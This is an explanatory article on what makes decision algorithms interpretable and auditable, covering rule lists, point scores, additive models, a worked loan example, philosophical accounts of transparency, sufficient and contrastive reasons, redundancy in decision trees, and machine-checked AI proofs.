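# Interpretability and auditability of white box algorithms

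## What a white box algorithm is

A white box algorithm turns inputs into a decision using a rule that a person can read and follow. Its opposite is a black box, a system whose rule is either kept hidden by its owner or open but too complex for a person to follow. The distinction matters most where algorithms decide things about people, such as who gets a loan or who stays in jail before trial. The person affected may want to know how the decision was made, and a regulator or court may want to know whether it was proper. Interpretability means that a person can understand the rule, while auditability means that someone can check the system and show others the evidence. The two often occur together, but a system can have one without the other.

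### Models, features and parameters

In this field, a model is a procedure that takes facts about a case, called features, and returns a prediction or a decision. For a loan, the features might include the applicant's debts and time in their current job. The parameters are the numbers inside the model that determine how the features combine, such as how many points the model deducts for a missed payment. Unlike the features, the parameters stay the same from one applicant to the next, until someone changes the model.

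Somebody or something has to choose the parameters. A credit committee can write them down, or a learning algorithm can search for the values that best fit past cases. The learning algorithm and the rule that comes out of it are separate objects, and one can be hard to follow while the other is easy. A good example is CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists), a learning algorithm that the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes. It looks for the list of if-then rules that makes this sum as small as possible:

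share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

Here λ is the penalty for each rule in the list. At λ = 0.01, an extra rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be worth adding. Rudin estimates that trying every possible list on a laptop could take until the end of the universe, even for a fairly small dataset. CORELS uses theorems to rule out huge numbers of lists without trying them, and it found the best list for criminal records from Broward County, Florida, in under a minute. Almost anyone can read the three rules it found, though few people could follow the search. "White box algorithm" refers to the rule that decides the cases, whatever process produced it.

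### Secret rules and complicated rules

There are two quite different ways for a model to be a black box, and Rudin separates them: the function may be too complicated for any human to comprehend, or it may be proprietary. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again after release, seems to be purely the proprietary kind. It takes in more than 130 factors and its owner treats the formula as a trade secret, yet Rudin reads its documentation as describing a model that people could interpret if they were allowed to see it. (With 130 factors, "interpret" would presumably mean something more laborious than reading three rules.)

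A deep neural network has the other problem, which is that a person cannot follow its rule even when the rule is public. It consists of many layers of arithmetic, each feeding the next, with parameters that run into the millions. If its developer published all of them, a reader could in principle carry out every multiplication and still not know what most of the numbers stand for. Rudin grants that publication helps somewhat, since outsiders learn which variables the model uses and what form it has, and can try to analyze its parts.

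Rudin points out that a company that wants to keep its model secret has a reason to make it complicated, because a competitor could easily reverse-engineer a very simple one.

White-box access, which is permission to inspect a model's internals, is therefore different from a white box algorithm. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines white-box access as full access to the system. For a neural network, that covers the weights (its parameters), the activations (the intermediate values it computes for a given input), the gradients (how the output would change if one of these numbers changed slightly) and the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further). Black-box access only lets an auditor submit inputs and look at the outputs. Publishing a neural network gives everyone white-box access to it but does not make it a white box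 algorithm. If Rudin is right about COMPAS, releasing it would make it a white box algorithm.

Definitions of white-box access vary a little. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) includes the source code and training procedure but typically not the training data. Casper and colleagues put both code and data in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, along with documentation and the findings of internal evaluations. If an auditor reports having had "white-box access", readers therefore can't tell from the term alone which of these materials the auditor saw.

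The terms "black box" and "white box" come from software testing. In black-box testing, the tester derives test cases from the program's requirements alone. In white-box testing, the tester uses the program's internal structure to choose inputs that exercise particular parts of it. A tester can see all of the code without having checked it. Myers (2012), in *The Art of Software Testing*, gives the example of a small program with about 100 trillion distinct paths. At five minutes per test, trying them all would take roughly a billion years.

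The terms "white box" and "black box" were used in engineering before they were used in AI. In a preface to the 1961 edition of *Cybernetics*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1948) called a circuit a white box if its designers had built it to a definite structural plan, and a black box if observers knew what it did but not necessarily how. He also described the terms as "convenient and figurative expressions of not very well determined usage", which is still a fair description.

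### The main readable forms

Four kinds of model come up again and again as candidates for being white boxes.

A decision tree is a branching set of questions. The reader starts at the top, answers the first question about the case, follows the matching branch to the next question, and continues until a branch ends in a decision.

A rule list is a series of if-then rules checked in order, and the first rule that fits a case determines the prediction. The list that CORELS found in the Broward County data first predicts an arrest within two years for any man aged 18 to 20. If that rule doesn't apply, it predicts an arrest for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and then for anyone with more than three prior offenses. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

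A point score gives each fact a whole number of points and adds them up. Such scores long predate machine learning. Rudin traces them back to a criminological model of 1928, and physicians have devised hundreds by hand. A learning algorithm produced one five-line score that estimates the risk of arrest within three years of release from prison. For instance, a person gets a point for having two or more prior arrests and loses one for being 40 or older at release. A total of 0 means a risk of 26.9%, a total of 1 means 50.0%, and the maximum of 4 means 95.3%.

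A generalized additive model replaces the fixed points with curves, one for each feature. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, writes the general formula, for m features, as

g(y) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₘ(xₘ)

Each x is the value of a feature, and each f is a curve that gives that feature's contribution at each value. β₀ is a constant starting amount, and y is the prediction. The link function g converts the prediction to the scale on which the contributions add up. For yes-or-no predictions, the usual choice is the logit, log(y / (1 − y)), so a sum of zero means a probability of 50%. To predict disease risk from a health check, one reads the contribution of blood pressure off the first curve, the contribution of body-mass index off the second, and so on for the remaining measurements, then adds them up.

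This form is appealing because, as *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability* (2022) explains, the plotted curves describe exactly how the model computes a prediction, and each feature's contribution does not depend on the values of the others. That independence is also a limitation, because features in real data often interact. A common remedy is to add terms for pairs of features, f(x₁, x₂), which people usually inspect as heatmaps. In Koike's tests on a bike-sharing dataset, allowing pairs cut the typical error of one such model from about 100 to about 49, but heatmaps are harder to read than curves.

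Point scores are a type of additive model. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes scoring systems as a special case of linear models, linear models as a special case of additive models, and additive models as a special case of generalized additive models. For example, the logit link gives exactly the risks listed for the arrest score above if β₀ is −1 and each "curve" is a step that adds or subtracts one point.

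None of these forms guarantees that the model is sensible. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) shows an additive model, with some pair terms, that predicts a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. In its asthma graph, a history of asthma lowers the predicted risk. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had treated asthmatic patients more aggressively, but anyone who used the model to decide which patients needed care would have drawn a dangerous conclusion. Because the model was readable, a physician could spot the problem on the graph.

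The form also does not guarantee that a person can understand the model. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argues that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, since a big enough one can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, likewise describe decision trees as harder to interpret the larger they grow. A small tree is simulatable, meaning that a person can work out its output by hand. A larger one is at best decomposable, meaning that a person can still say what each part means. A very large one with complicated features is neither. Koike argues that additive models can also be hard to interpret, because their learned curves and heatmaps are often so jagged that a practitioner cannot compare them with what is known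 about the subject.

Readability also depends on the reader. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, takes up the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition of opacity, on which a process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know all of its relevant elements. On this view, a model can be a white box to the statistician who fitted it and a black box to the applicant it turned down. Defining a white box as a model that a person can follow therefore leaves open which person, and how much training and time they have.

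### A loan model with eight cases

The following loan model is an invention for illustration, small enough to print whole. It has three features, each of which is either true (1) or false (0) of an applicant:

- M: the applicant missed a payment in the last year (3 points)
- D: the applicant's debts are above 40% of income (2 points)
- J: the applicant has been in the current job for under two years (1 point)

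The score is 3M + 2D + J, and the lender refuses the loan at 3 points or more. The parameters are the three point values and the threshold of 3. The cut-offs of 40% and two years are the same kind of choice, made earlier when someone defined D and J.

With three yes-or-no features there are only 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible applicants as far as the model is concerned:

| Missed payment (M) | High debts (D) | New job (J) | Score | Decision |
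|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0 | approve |
| no | no | yes | 1 | approve |
| no | yes | no | 2 | approve |
| no | yes | yes | 3 | refuse |
| yes | no | no | 3 | refuse |
| yes | no | yes | 4 | refuse |
| yes | yes | no | 5 | refuse |
| yes | yes | yes | 6 | refuse |

Five of the eight end in refusal and three in approval. The same rule can be written in one line without arithmetic: refuse if M is true, or if D and J are both true. If M is true, the applicant already has 3 points, which is enough for refusal regardless of the other features. If M is false, the applicant can reach 3 points only by having both D and J (2 + 1).

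The model can also take any of the other readable forms. As a rule list, it reads: if M, refuse; otherwise, if D and J, refuse; otherwise, approve. As a tree, it first checks for missed payments, then checks the debts of applicants who have missed none, and then checks the job of those whose debts are high. As an additive model, it has three simple curves. The curve for debts is 0 up to 40% of income and 2 above that, so applicants at 41% and 90% both get 2 points.

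Because the model is so small, even black-box access would be enough to learn every decision it can make. An outsider could submit one application of each of the eight possible kinds and record the answers, but could not tell from them whether the lender was using points, a list or a tree. This method would not work for a large model, because with 130 yes-or-no features the number of possible applicants has 40 digits. Casper and colleagues note more generally that AI systems have far too many possible inputs for anyone to understand them completely from inputs and outputs alone.

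### Interpretability and auditability

Lipton observed in 2016 that interpretability had no formal technical meaning and that papers used the word for several different things. As a working definition, interpretability is the degree to which a person can read a model's rule and follow how it turns inputs into a decision. Casper and colleagues define an audit as a structured evaluation of how well models and methods meet specific criteria. Auditability here means that a system and its records allow people to examine the system against a stated standard, with evidence that others can check.

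The loan model is about as interpretable as a model can be. Suppose the lender publishes it on its website and then refuses an applicant who has high debts but has missed no payments and has held the same job for six years. The applicant's score is 2, which qualifies for a loan under the published rule, so anyone can see that something went wrong. But the lender kept no record of the input values or the version of the rule it used. A clerk may have entered the wrong start date for the job, or the lender may have used an older rule with a threshold of 2, in which case it has probably refused other people in the same position. An auditor who understands the published rule still can't tell which of these happened.

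## Tracing a decision step by step

In the loan model, an applicant with a missed payment and high debts who is not in a new job has M = 1, D = 1 and J = 0, and the lender refuses. A trace is the ordered record of the operations that led from one input to one decision. For this applicant it takes seven lines:

1. Read the inputs: M = 1, D = 1, J = 0.
2. Work out the points for the missed payment: 3 × 1 = 3.
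3. Work out the points for high debts: 2 × 1 = 2.
4. Work out the points for a new job: 1 × 0 = 0.
5. Add the points: 3 + 2 + 0 = 5.
6. Compare the total with the threshold: 5 ≥ 3 is true.
7. Return "refuse".

Anyone with a pencil can repeat these steps and check each one.

The trace depends on how the lender programmed the rule. With the rule list in place of the points, the opening rule ("if M, refuse") would have settled the case, and the trace would consist of one question and its answer. The two programs agree about every possible applicant, yet only the points program does anything with this applicant's debts. Even there the debts made no difference, since the missed payment was already enough for refusal. (Whether a redundant step counts among the reasons for a decision is a separate question.)

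### Every program has a trace

The philosopher Kathleen Creel points out in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2019) that it is always possible to trace the path a program took, so defining a white box algorithm as one whose decisions a person can trace would not exclude any algorithm.

A neural network's decision can also be traced step by step. In *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees*, Jo, Aghaei and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Its 12 features connect to 100 units in a middle layer, which connect to the output, so each prediction involves 12 × 100 + 100 = 1,300 multiplications, one per connection. At ten seconds each, a person with a calculator could do them in under four hours. That person would then have a complete and correct trace, but probably no better idea of why the network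 put a particular individual below $50,000. Creel makes much the same point about networks that classify images, where an observer could follow every neuron's response and still not know how much each one contributed to the result.

A useful definition therefore has to ask for more than a trace. Philosophers of science and computer scientists have proposed several further conditions.

### Steps that a person could examine

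In passages that Creel quotes from *Extending Ourselves* (2004), Paul Humphreys described scientific computer simulations as too fast for people to follow in detail. He suggested that the process would become transparent if someone slowed the computation down until a human could, in principle, examine each step. He also asked that each step be methodologically acceptable, individually and in combination with the others.

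Creel objects that the obstacle to tracing a program is its length rather than its speed. Even the simplest calculation on a modern computer runs too fast to watch, but anyone can inspect the code and logs afterwards. Checking a long program by hand, however, could take more than a lifetime. Requiring only that a program be traceable "in principle" ignores this problem, and every program would meet that standard. Creel adds that even someone with enough time might not understand how all the steps interact to produce the result.

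In later work Humphreys separated ordinary opacity, which depends on the person and the time, from "essential" opacity, which a person cannot overcome because of the kind of being they are. Other philosophers have found Humphreys's definition too restrictive. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that opacity comes in degrees. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, proposes instead that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, holds that some opacity does not come from the limitations of the people involved, in which case more time or training would presumably not remove it.

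Beisbart's proposal handles the census network well. After four hours of arithmetic, a person knows every step but still finds it hard to understand why the outcome arose, so the network is still quite opaque under the proposal. The loan model is hardly opaque. But the proposal gives no way to measure the difficulty, and two people could disagree about how opaque a medium-sized tree is without either being wrong.

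### Lipton's three conditions

Lipton replaces "in principle" with a time limit. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation behind a prediction. He admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but argues that human capacity is so limited that the ambiguity might span only several orders of magnitude. But three orders of magnitude separate one minute from nearly 17 hours, so an afternoon spent on the census network could count as either reasonable or unreasonable.

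Lipton's condition of decomposability requires each input, parameter and calculation in a model to have an intuitive explanation. The loan model meets this condition. The 2, for example, is the number of points for debts above 40% of income. But Lipton warns against accepting such explanations blindly. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination might be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. This is plausibly because vulnerable people get vaccinated more often, so vaccination indicates vulnerability when the model has no other information about it. A reader could take the positive weight to mean that vaccines cause flu, an explanation that is intuitive but false.

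Algorithmic transparency, in Lipton's sense, concerns the learning algorithm. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training will reach a single solution, even on an unseen dataset. Writing in 2016, Lipton saw no such guarantee for deep learning. CORELS would do well on this condition because it certifies that it has found the best rule list. Algorithmic transparency matters most to someone who plans to retrain a model on new data, and helps little in following a single decision. It doesn't apply if a credit committee wrote the loan model's points by hand, since no learning algorithm was used.

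Later authors have changed what the term means. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compare sixteen interpretable methods and sort them by Lipton's three conditions, but they call a model algorithmically transparent if the mathematical process from input to output is open to scrutiny. Their examples include k-nearest neighbors, a method that bases its prediction on the stored cases most similar to the new one. Taken literally, this definition would also include a published neural network, which brings back the original problem. Billa and colleagues seem to mean something narrower, since they add that such models rest on clear mathematical axioms. A person can explain k-nearest neighbors in one sentence, which nobody can do for the rule inside a trained network. But working through a k-nearest neighbors prediction by hand is much harder, because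 on the census data, the version that Jo and colleagues trained has to compare each new person with 22,621 stored ones.

### The size of the model and the length of the path

Lipton notes that simulatability may come in two versions, one based on the total size of the model and the other on the amount of computation needed for a single prediction. These can be very different in a decision tree, because adding questions may increase the tree's total size much faster than the number of questions any one case passes through.

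Jo and colleagues provide figures that show the gap. They propose a measure called decision complexity, defined as the minimum number of parameters a model needs to make a prediction on a new case. For a tree they count all the nodes, meaning its questions and its endings, and for a neural network they count the connections. They trained both kinds of model on three datasets:

| What the model predicts | Nodes in the tree | Connections in the network |
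|---|---|---|
| Whether a person will reoffend | 779 | 700 |
| Whether a person earns over $50,000 | 5,101 | 1,300 |
| Whether a person has good credit | 329 | 2,100 |

By this count, the tree is more complex than the network on two of the three datasets, and about four times as complex on the census data. This fits Lipton's remark that a deep tree could be less transparent than a compact network.

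But each person's case follows only one path through a tree. A tree of 5,101 nodes, with two branches at each question, has 2,551 endpoints, and if the tree is well balanced, a case reaches one of them after at most 12 questions. Trees grown from real data are often lopsided, so some paths will be longer. In the network, every case passes through all 1,300 connections. The tree is therefore harder to grasp as a whole but far easier to follow for any one person's case. Counting all of its nodes fits Jo and colleagues' definition rather badly, since a single prediction does not use them all. Their ratings don't follow the count either, since they give the large trees "medium" simulatability and the networks "low".

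Which size matters depends on what someone wants to know. A person whom the tree has put below $50,000 can see why by reading a dozen answers. An inspector checking whether the tree ever gives an absurd result has 2,551 endings to consider, which would take more than a working week at a minute each. Billa and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting their trees to a depth of six, and therefore to at most 64 endings.

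### Functional, structural and run transparency

Lipton's conditions apply to a model as someone might write it on paper. Lenders and scientists use programs that run on real machines with real data, and errors can occur at each level. Creel therefore distinguishes three forms of transparency.

Functional transparency means knowing the algorithm, the high-level rules by which a program turns an input into an output. Creel's example of a program that may lack it comes from genetic programming, in which a computer assembles programs from a large pool of fragments and tests them on a task. It then swaps and mutates parts of the most successful programs, and repeats the process many times. The final program may work well but be so long and unintuitive that nobody can say what its algorithm is. Programs written by people can have the same problem. Climate models combine sub-models of the atmosphere,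 oceans, ice and vegetation, and programmers often make these fit together with "kludges", local fixes without theoretical justification. The kludges can make the model's actual algorithm different from the tidy one it appears to have.

Structural transparency means knowing how the code carries out the algorithm. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, implemented the same model with two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB. When they compared the results, they found coding errors, as well as differences in the accuracy of numerical integration that they had to resolve. Creel reports that cosmologists had been unaware of the integration errors until then, even though they knew what the software was supposed to calculate.

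Run transparency means knowing what happened when a program ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and input data it used. When scientists send telescopes up on balloons to measure the cosmic microwave background, cosmic rays can flip bits in the equipment and corrupt the data. The algorithm and code may be flawless, so studying them would not reveal the problem. Creel's other example is the risk scores that courts use. If the police are more likely to arrest members of one race for the same crime, a score based on prior arrests will reflect that disparity, and studying the code will not reveal it.

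These two examples differ more than their shared label suggests. A detailed enough trace would reveal a flipped bit, because a number would change between one step and the next for no reason. Even a complete trace of a risk score would not reveal biased policing, because the number of prior arrests and the arithmetic would both be correct. A trace starts from the inputs, so learning how they came about requires other evidence, such as how the police collected the data.

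In the loan model, functional transparency means knowing that the lender refuses a loan at 3 points or more. If the programmer typed "more than 3" by mistake, the lender's staff and customers would still believe they knew the rule, and only someone who examined the code or tested a score of exactly 3 would discover the mistake. If the code was correct but a clerk recorded a missed payment that never happened, the fault would be in the run, and finding it would require a record of the inputs.

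Creel argues that a person can have any one of these forms without the others, and that Humphreys was wrong to expect that breaking a process into acceptable steps would also yield an explicit algorithm. The census network shows why acceptable steps might not yield one.

### One path and the whole model

The mistyped threshold also bears on whether a person must be able to trace one decision or all of them, which Lipton's definition leaves open. Both versions of the program refuse the applicant with 5 points, and the two traces differ only at step 6, which reads "5 > 3" instead of "5 ≥ 3". The error changes the decision for only two of the eight kinds of applicant, those with exactly 3 points, so someone who traced the other six could find the correct decision every time.

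Creel imagines a more extreme case, a program so complicated that a person can trace only one path through it, the one where the input is invalid and the program immediately prints an error message. If one traceable path were enough, this program would count as transparent, and whether any model qualified would depend only on whether a person could trace its simplest path. Creel accepts that it is reasonable to discuss the transparency of individual predictions, as long as nobody treats it as a substitute for the transparency of the model.

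Creel thinks that requiring people to be able to trace every path is closer but still not right. The number of possible inputs may be infinite, and a person cannot know that they have covered all the paths without a map of how the program's parts fit together. On this view, people need the map, and having it enables them to trace any given path.

This objection is much weaker for a very small model. Eight traces cover everything the loan model can do, and anyone who compares them will soon notice that a missed payment always leads to refusal. A person could spend a week tracing all 2,551 paths in the census tree and end up with a separate condition for each, but no short statement of what the tree does.

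### Two awkward models

A list of 10,000 plain if-then rules would be hard to classify under any of these definitions. A case that fits rule 1 has a trace of one step, but a case that fits only the last rule requires 10,000 checks, which take about 14 hours at five seconds each. The list is therefore simulatable for some cases and not for others. Arranging the rules in order is part of the problem, since a balanced tree with 10,000 endings reaches any of them within 14 questions. The list seems decomposable because anyone can read each rule, but rule 5,000 applies only to people whom the previous 4,999 rules did not fit, and hardly anyone could say who those people are. The final "everyone else" in the short list that CORELS found also depends on the rules above it, but a reader can keep all of those rules in mind.

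The opposite problem arises when a model is tiny but its features have no names. Suppose the lender publishes the loan model as "refuse if x₁ = 1, or if x₂ and x₃ are both 1", without defining the x's. The model would be easy to simulate by hand, and the trace would contain the same numbers as before. It even seems to have functional transparency by Creel's definition, because the rule is public and complete. But it fails Lipton's test of decomposability, which he says disqualifies some models with anonymous or heavily engineered features. An applicant who learned that x₁ = 1 caused the refusal could check the logic, but wouldn't know that x₁ stood for a missed payment and so couldn't object that she had never missed one.

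So simulatability and decomposability can come apart in both directions. A white box algorithm in any useful sense needs a good measure of both.

### Proofs that a computer has checked

A mathematical proof is a trace that someone can check without understanding it, because each step must follow from earlier ones. Lean, a proof assistant, is a program that checks every step of a proof written in its formal language. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence announced that its AI system had proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed years earlier. The conjecture is that if a polynomial takes strings of 0s and 1s as inputs, has values between 0 and 1, and varies enough across inputs, then at least one bit substantially influences its value. It implies that quantum computers cannot answer yes-or-no questions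 about random inputs with exponentially fewer queries to the data than ordinary computers need. According to the company's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the system had a complete proof on the third day of its run, and Lean accepted it.

Two days after the announcement, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that he had not yet understood the proof. He believed it because it had a Lean certificate and because human experts had gone over it and understood it. Those experts included four researchers who had proved a special case that August, and they had already written an exposition. Lean's check did not give anyone this understanding, so people who knew the field well had to work it out by reading the proof.

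A proof can be readable and still be wrong. In 2019 Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein announced a 19-page proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture that turned out to be wrong. At the time, Aaronson wrote in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)* that it looked "very approachable and clear", though he had not yet studied it carefully.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, is at the other extreme. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it on November 20, 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean code, without a paper for human readers. Reading it at five seconds a line, eight hours a day, would take about eight years. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, two independent tools confirmed that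 the code proves exactly that statement, and several proof checkers, some written by third parties in different programming languages, accepted the proof. People had to understand only the short formal statement, not the argument.

*After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the number theorist Kevin Buzzard on the result: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) expects mathematicians to be satisfied only when they can explain and reconstruct the ideas for themselves, which he thinks will probably take years.

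Some critics think that a proof nobody understands is missing something essential. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objects that such work puts technical validity ahead of clarity and understanding, and adds that no mathematician can confirm the proof with full certainty. The objection about certainty is hard to sustain after so many independent checks, but the one about understanding is accurate. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that the AI "proofs" don't qualify as proofs because a proof has to be shareable, intelligible and a source of insight. This is partly a dispute about the word "proof", since both sides can agree that the Riemann hypothesis is true and that no one can yet explain why.

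All 17 million lines meet Humphreys's condition, at least in its "in principle" form, since a person could examine any of them. The proof exceeds Lipton's time limit. Beisbart's proposal fits best because it allows the Aaronson-Ambainis proof to have become less opaque as experts came to understand it, even though none of its steps changed.

A computer could check the census network's 1,300 multiplications in the same way, and much more quickly. The person whose income the network put below $50,000 would then know for certain only that it had calculated that answer correctly from those inputs. The Riemann proof, by contrast, settles a question that mathematicians had understood and cared about for more than 160 years.

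## The steps of a decision and the reasons for it

The applicant with 5 points has a missed payment and high debts but no new job. The trace for this applicant is complete and correct, but it includes 2 points for high debts that made no difference to the refusal. An adviser who read the trace as a list of reasons might tell the applicant to pay off some debt, and the lender would then refuse the loan again.

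To find out which facts made a difference, one has to check what the model would do with other applicants who share some of the same facts, because a single trace does not show this.

### Sufficient and contrastive reasons

Let f be the model, x the applicant's facts, and S a set of features. The facts in S fix the decision if

f(x on S, z elsewhere) = f(x) for every possible z

Here z stands for any other applicant, and the bracket describes someone with x's values for the features in S and z's values for the rest. A sufficient reason is a set of this kind from which no fact can be removed without breaking the guarantee. For the applicant with 5 points, {M} is the only sufficient reason. The set {M, D} also guarantees a refusal, but D can be removed from it.

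The facts in S can alter the decision if

f(z on S, x elsewhere) ≠ f(x) for at least one z

A contrastive reason is a smallest set S of features that can change the decision when their values change and the other features stay fixed. For the same applicant it is again {M}, since without the missed payment the score would be 2. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) treats sufficient reasons as answers to "Why?" and contrastive reasons as answers to "Why not?", that is, why the model did not give a different decision.

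Applicants whose only problem is a missed payment have 3 points, and those who also have a new job have 4. The reasons for refusing them are the same as for the applicant with 5 points, although the three scores differ.

### How each kind of reason yields the other

An applicant with all three problems has 6 points and two sufficient reasons. The missed payment guarantees 3 points, which is enough, so {M} is one. Neither high debts nor a new job is enough alone, but together they also guarantee 3 points, so {D, J} is the other.

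The contrastive reasons come from trying out changes. Removing the missed payment (M) leaves 3 points, and changing both the debts (D) and the job (J) also leaves 3, so the lender would still refuse in either case. Changing M and D leaves 1 point, and changing M and J leaves 2. Either pair of changes would reverse the refusal, so the contrastive reasons are {M, D} and {M, J}.

Anyone who has one of these lists can work out the other without consulting the model, by finding its minimal hitting sets. A hitting set shares at least one member with every set on a list, and it is minimal if removing any member would leave some set on the list unhit. To hit both {M} and {D, J}, a set needs M and either D or J, which gives {M, D} and {M, J}. To hit both {M, D} and {M, J}, a set needs either M or both D and J, which gives back {M} and {D, J}.

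This works for every model of this kind. If a sufficient reason and a contrastive reason had no fact in common, changing only the contrastive facts could alter the decision even though the unchanged sufficient facts guaranteed it. That is impossible, so the two must overlap. Conversely, if a set of facts overlaps with every contrastive reason, the facts outside the set contain no complete contrastive reason. Changing them therefore cannot alter the decision, so the set guarantees it. It follows that a fact appears in some sufficient reason exactly when it appears in some contrastive reason. The debts of the applicant with 5 points appear in neither kind of reason.

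The two kinds of reason have different uses. The lender could truthfully tell the applicant with 6 points that the missed payment was enough for a refusal. But if she reapplied once it was more than a year old, she would still have 3 points and get another refusal. She would have learned from either contrastive reason that a second fact also had to change. However, a contrastive reason doesn't show whether a person can make the change. The applicant can't undo a missed payment, for example, and can only wait until it is more than a year old.

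### Redundant steps in decision trees

A decision tree can leave out some idle facts and still include others in its path. The loan tree tests missed payments first, so it never tests the debts of the applicant with 5 points. When it refuses an applicant with no missed payments, high debts and a new job, its path includes all three facts, in that order. The only sufficient reason for the refusal is {D, J}, the high debts and the new job, so the clean payment record is an idle fact.

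Rearranging the tree does not solve this, because every tree that computes the loan model has at least one redundant path. Every path includes the question at the top. If that question is about missed payments, it is redundant for the applicant just described. If it is about debts or the job, it is redundant for an applicant whose only problem is a missed payment.

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020), in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, found an unnecessary check in a tree that the commercial tool Interpretable AI had learned from a well-known toy dataset about playing tennis. One path checks that the humidity is high and then that the sky is overcast, but an overcast sky is enough for that path's answer at any humidity.

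Their 2022 paper proves that the gap between a path and a reason can be arbitrarily large. Take the rule "x₁ or x₂ or … or xₘ", which a lender might use to refuse anyone who meets at least one of m disqualifying conditions. A tree that computes this rule exactly must check all m conditions before it approves an applicant who meets none of them, because any unchecked condition might be true. Now take a second applicant, who meets only the condition that the tree checked last. This applicant follows the same path up to the last question, so the tree again makes m checks. But the last condition is sufficient for refusal, so the other m − 1 facts on the path are redundant. With 100 conditions, the path is 100 times as long as the reason. This holds for every tree that computes the rule exactly, regardless of the order of its questions or the algorithm that learned it.

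Izza and colleagues also show that a tree has no redundancy only if every path is a sufficient reason. They expect such trees to be rare in practice because few rules allow them.

They then looked for redundancy in published trees, including four from OSDT and GOSDT, two tools that search for the best small tree and are explicitly intended to produce interpretable ones. In these four trees, between 55% and 75% of the paths contained redundant features, and on the worst path 60% of the features were redundant. That path, in a tree that classifies tic-tac-toe boards, checks five squares. An x in both the top-right and bottom-right squares is enough to determine the answer, so the other three checks are redundant.

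Another of the four trees predicts whether a person will reoffend. For a 20-year-old with two prior offenses and no juvenile crimes, the path to "yes" includes the absence of juvenile crimes, although the prediction would have been the same if there had been any. A defendant who read the path as an explanation might reasonably wonder why a clean juvenile record counted against him.

Four trees with five to nine paths each are a small sample, but Izza and colleagues provide broader evidence. They trained trees on public datasets with two learning tools and found that on average 32.1% of the paths were redundant with one tool and 46.9% with the other. In a tree for a lending dataset, 73% of the 23 paths were redundant, and these covered 80% of all possible inputs. All 24 example trees they list from textbooks and papers had at least one redundant path. However, a tree for recognizing handwritten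 digits had 61 paths, none of which were redundant.

Paths often had only modest redundancy. The tool with the lower average used at most six tests per case, and on most datasets about a fifth to a third of the features on its redundant paths, or one or two features, were unnecessary. Deep trees had much more redundancy. On one thyroid dataset, a path had 40 tests where five or six features would have been enough, though some of those tests probably repeated the same feature.

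### Removing the redundancy

Izza and colleagues conclude that if interpretability means having succinct explanations, then decision trees "ought not be deemed interpretable". But a computer can remove the redundant facts from a path, using a method described in the same paper. The method tries dropping each fact in turn and restores it if the remaining facts are compatible with any path that leads to a different decision.

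For the loan path "no missed payment (M), high debts (D), new job (J)", the method first drops M. The tree has two paths to approval, one for people with low debts and one for people with high debts and an older job. Both conflict with the remaining facts, so M stays out. Dropping D opens the path for people with low debts, so the method puts D back. It puts J back for a similar reason, which leaves {D, J}.

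Removing the redundancy from one path takes time at most proportional to the number of nodes in the tree times the number of features. With the Interpretable AI tool, training a tree took 70 seconds on average, while removing the redundancy took 0.06 seconds. Izza and colleagues therefore suggest calling trees interpretable for a different reason: software can quickly compute succinct and provably correct explanations from them, even if the paths themselves are not succinct.

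This is a good defense of trees, but it loses part of their original appeal, which was that people could read the explanation directly off the model. A person could apply the method to the loan tree in a minute, but for a tree with thousands of endings, like the one for the census data, they would have to trust a program or spend days comparing paths.

Whether the original criticism succeeds depends on what one wants from an explanation. Someone who only wants to follow the decision can still do so when the path includes one unnecessary step. That step matters more to someone who will act on the explanation. In an example from Izza and colleagues, an unnecessary step distracts a physician from the symptoms that are crucial for the diagnosis.

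### One decision can have billions of reasons

Removing redundancy from a path produces one sufficient reason, but the decision may have many others. Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees*, trained trees on 90 datasets and counted the reasons for individual decisions. The decision for one image of a handwritten digit had 482,185,073,664 sufficient reasons. Two of the reasons they display for this image differ in many pixels.

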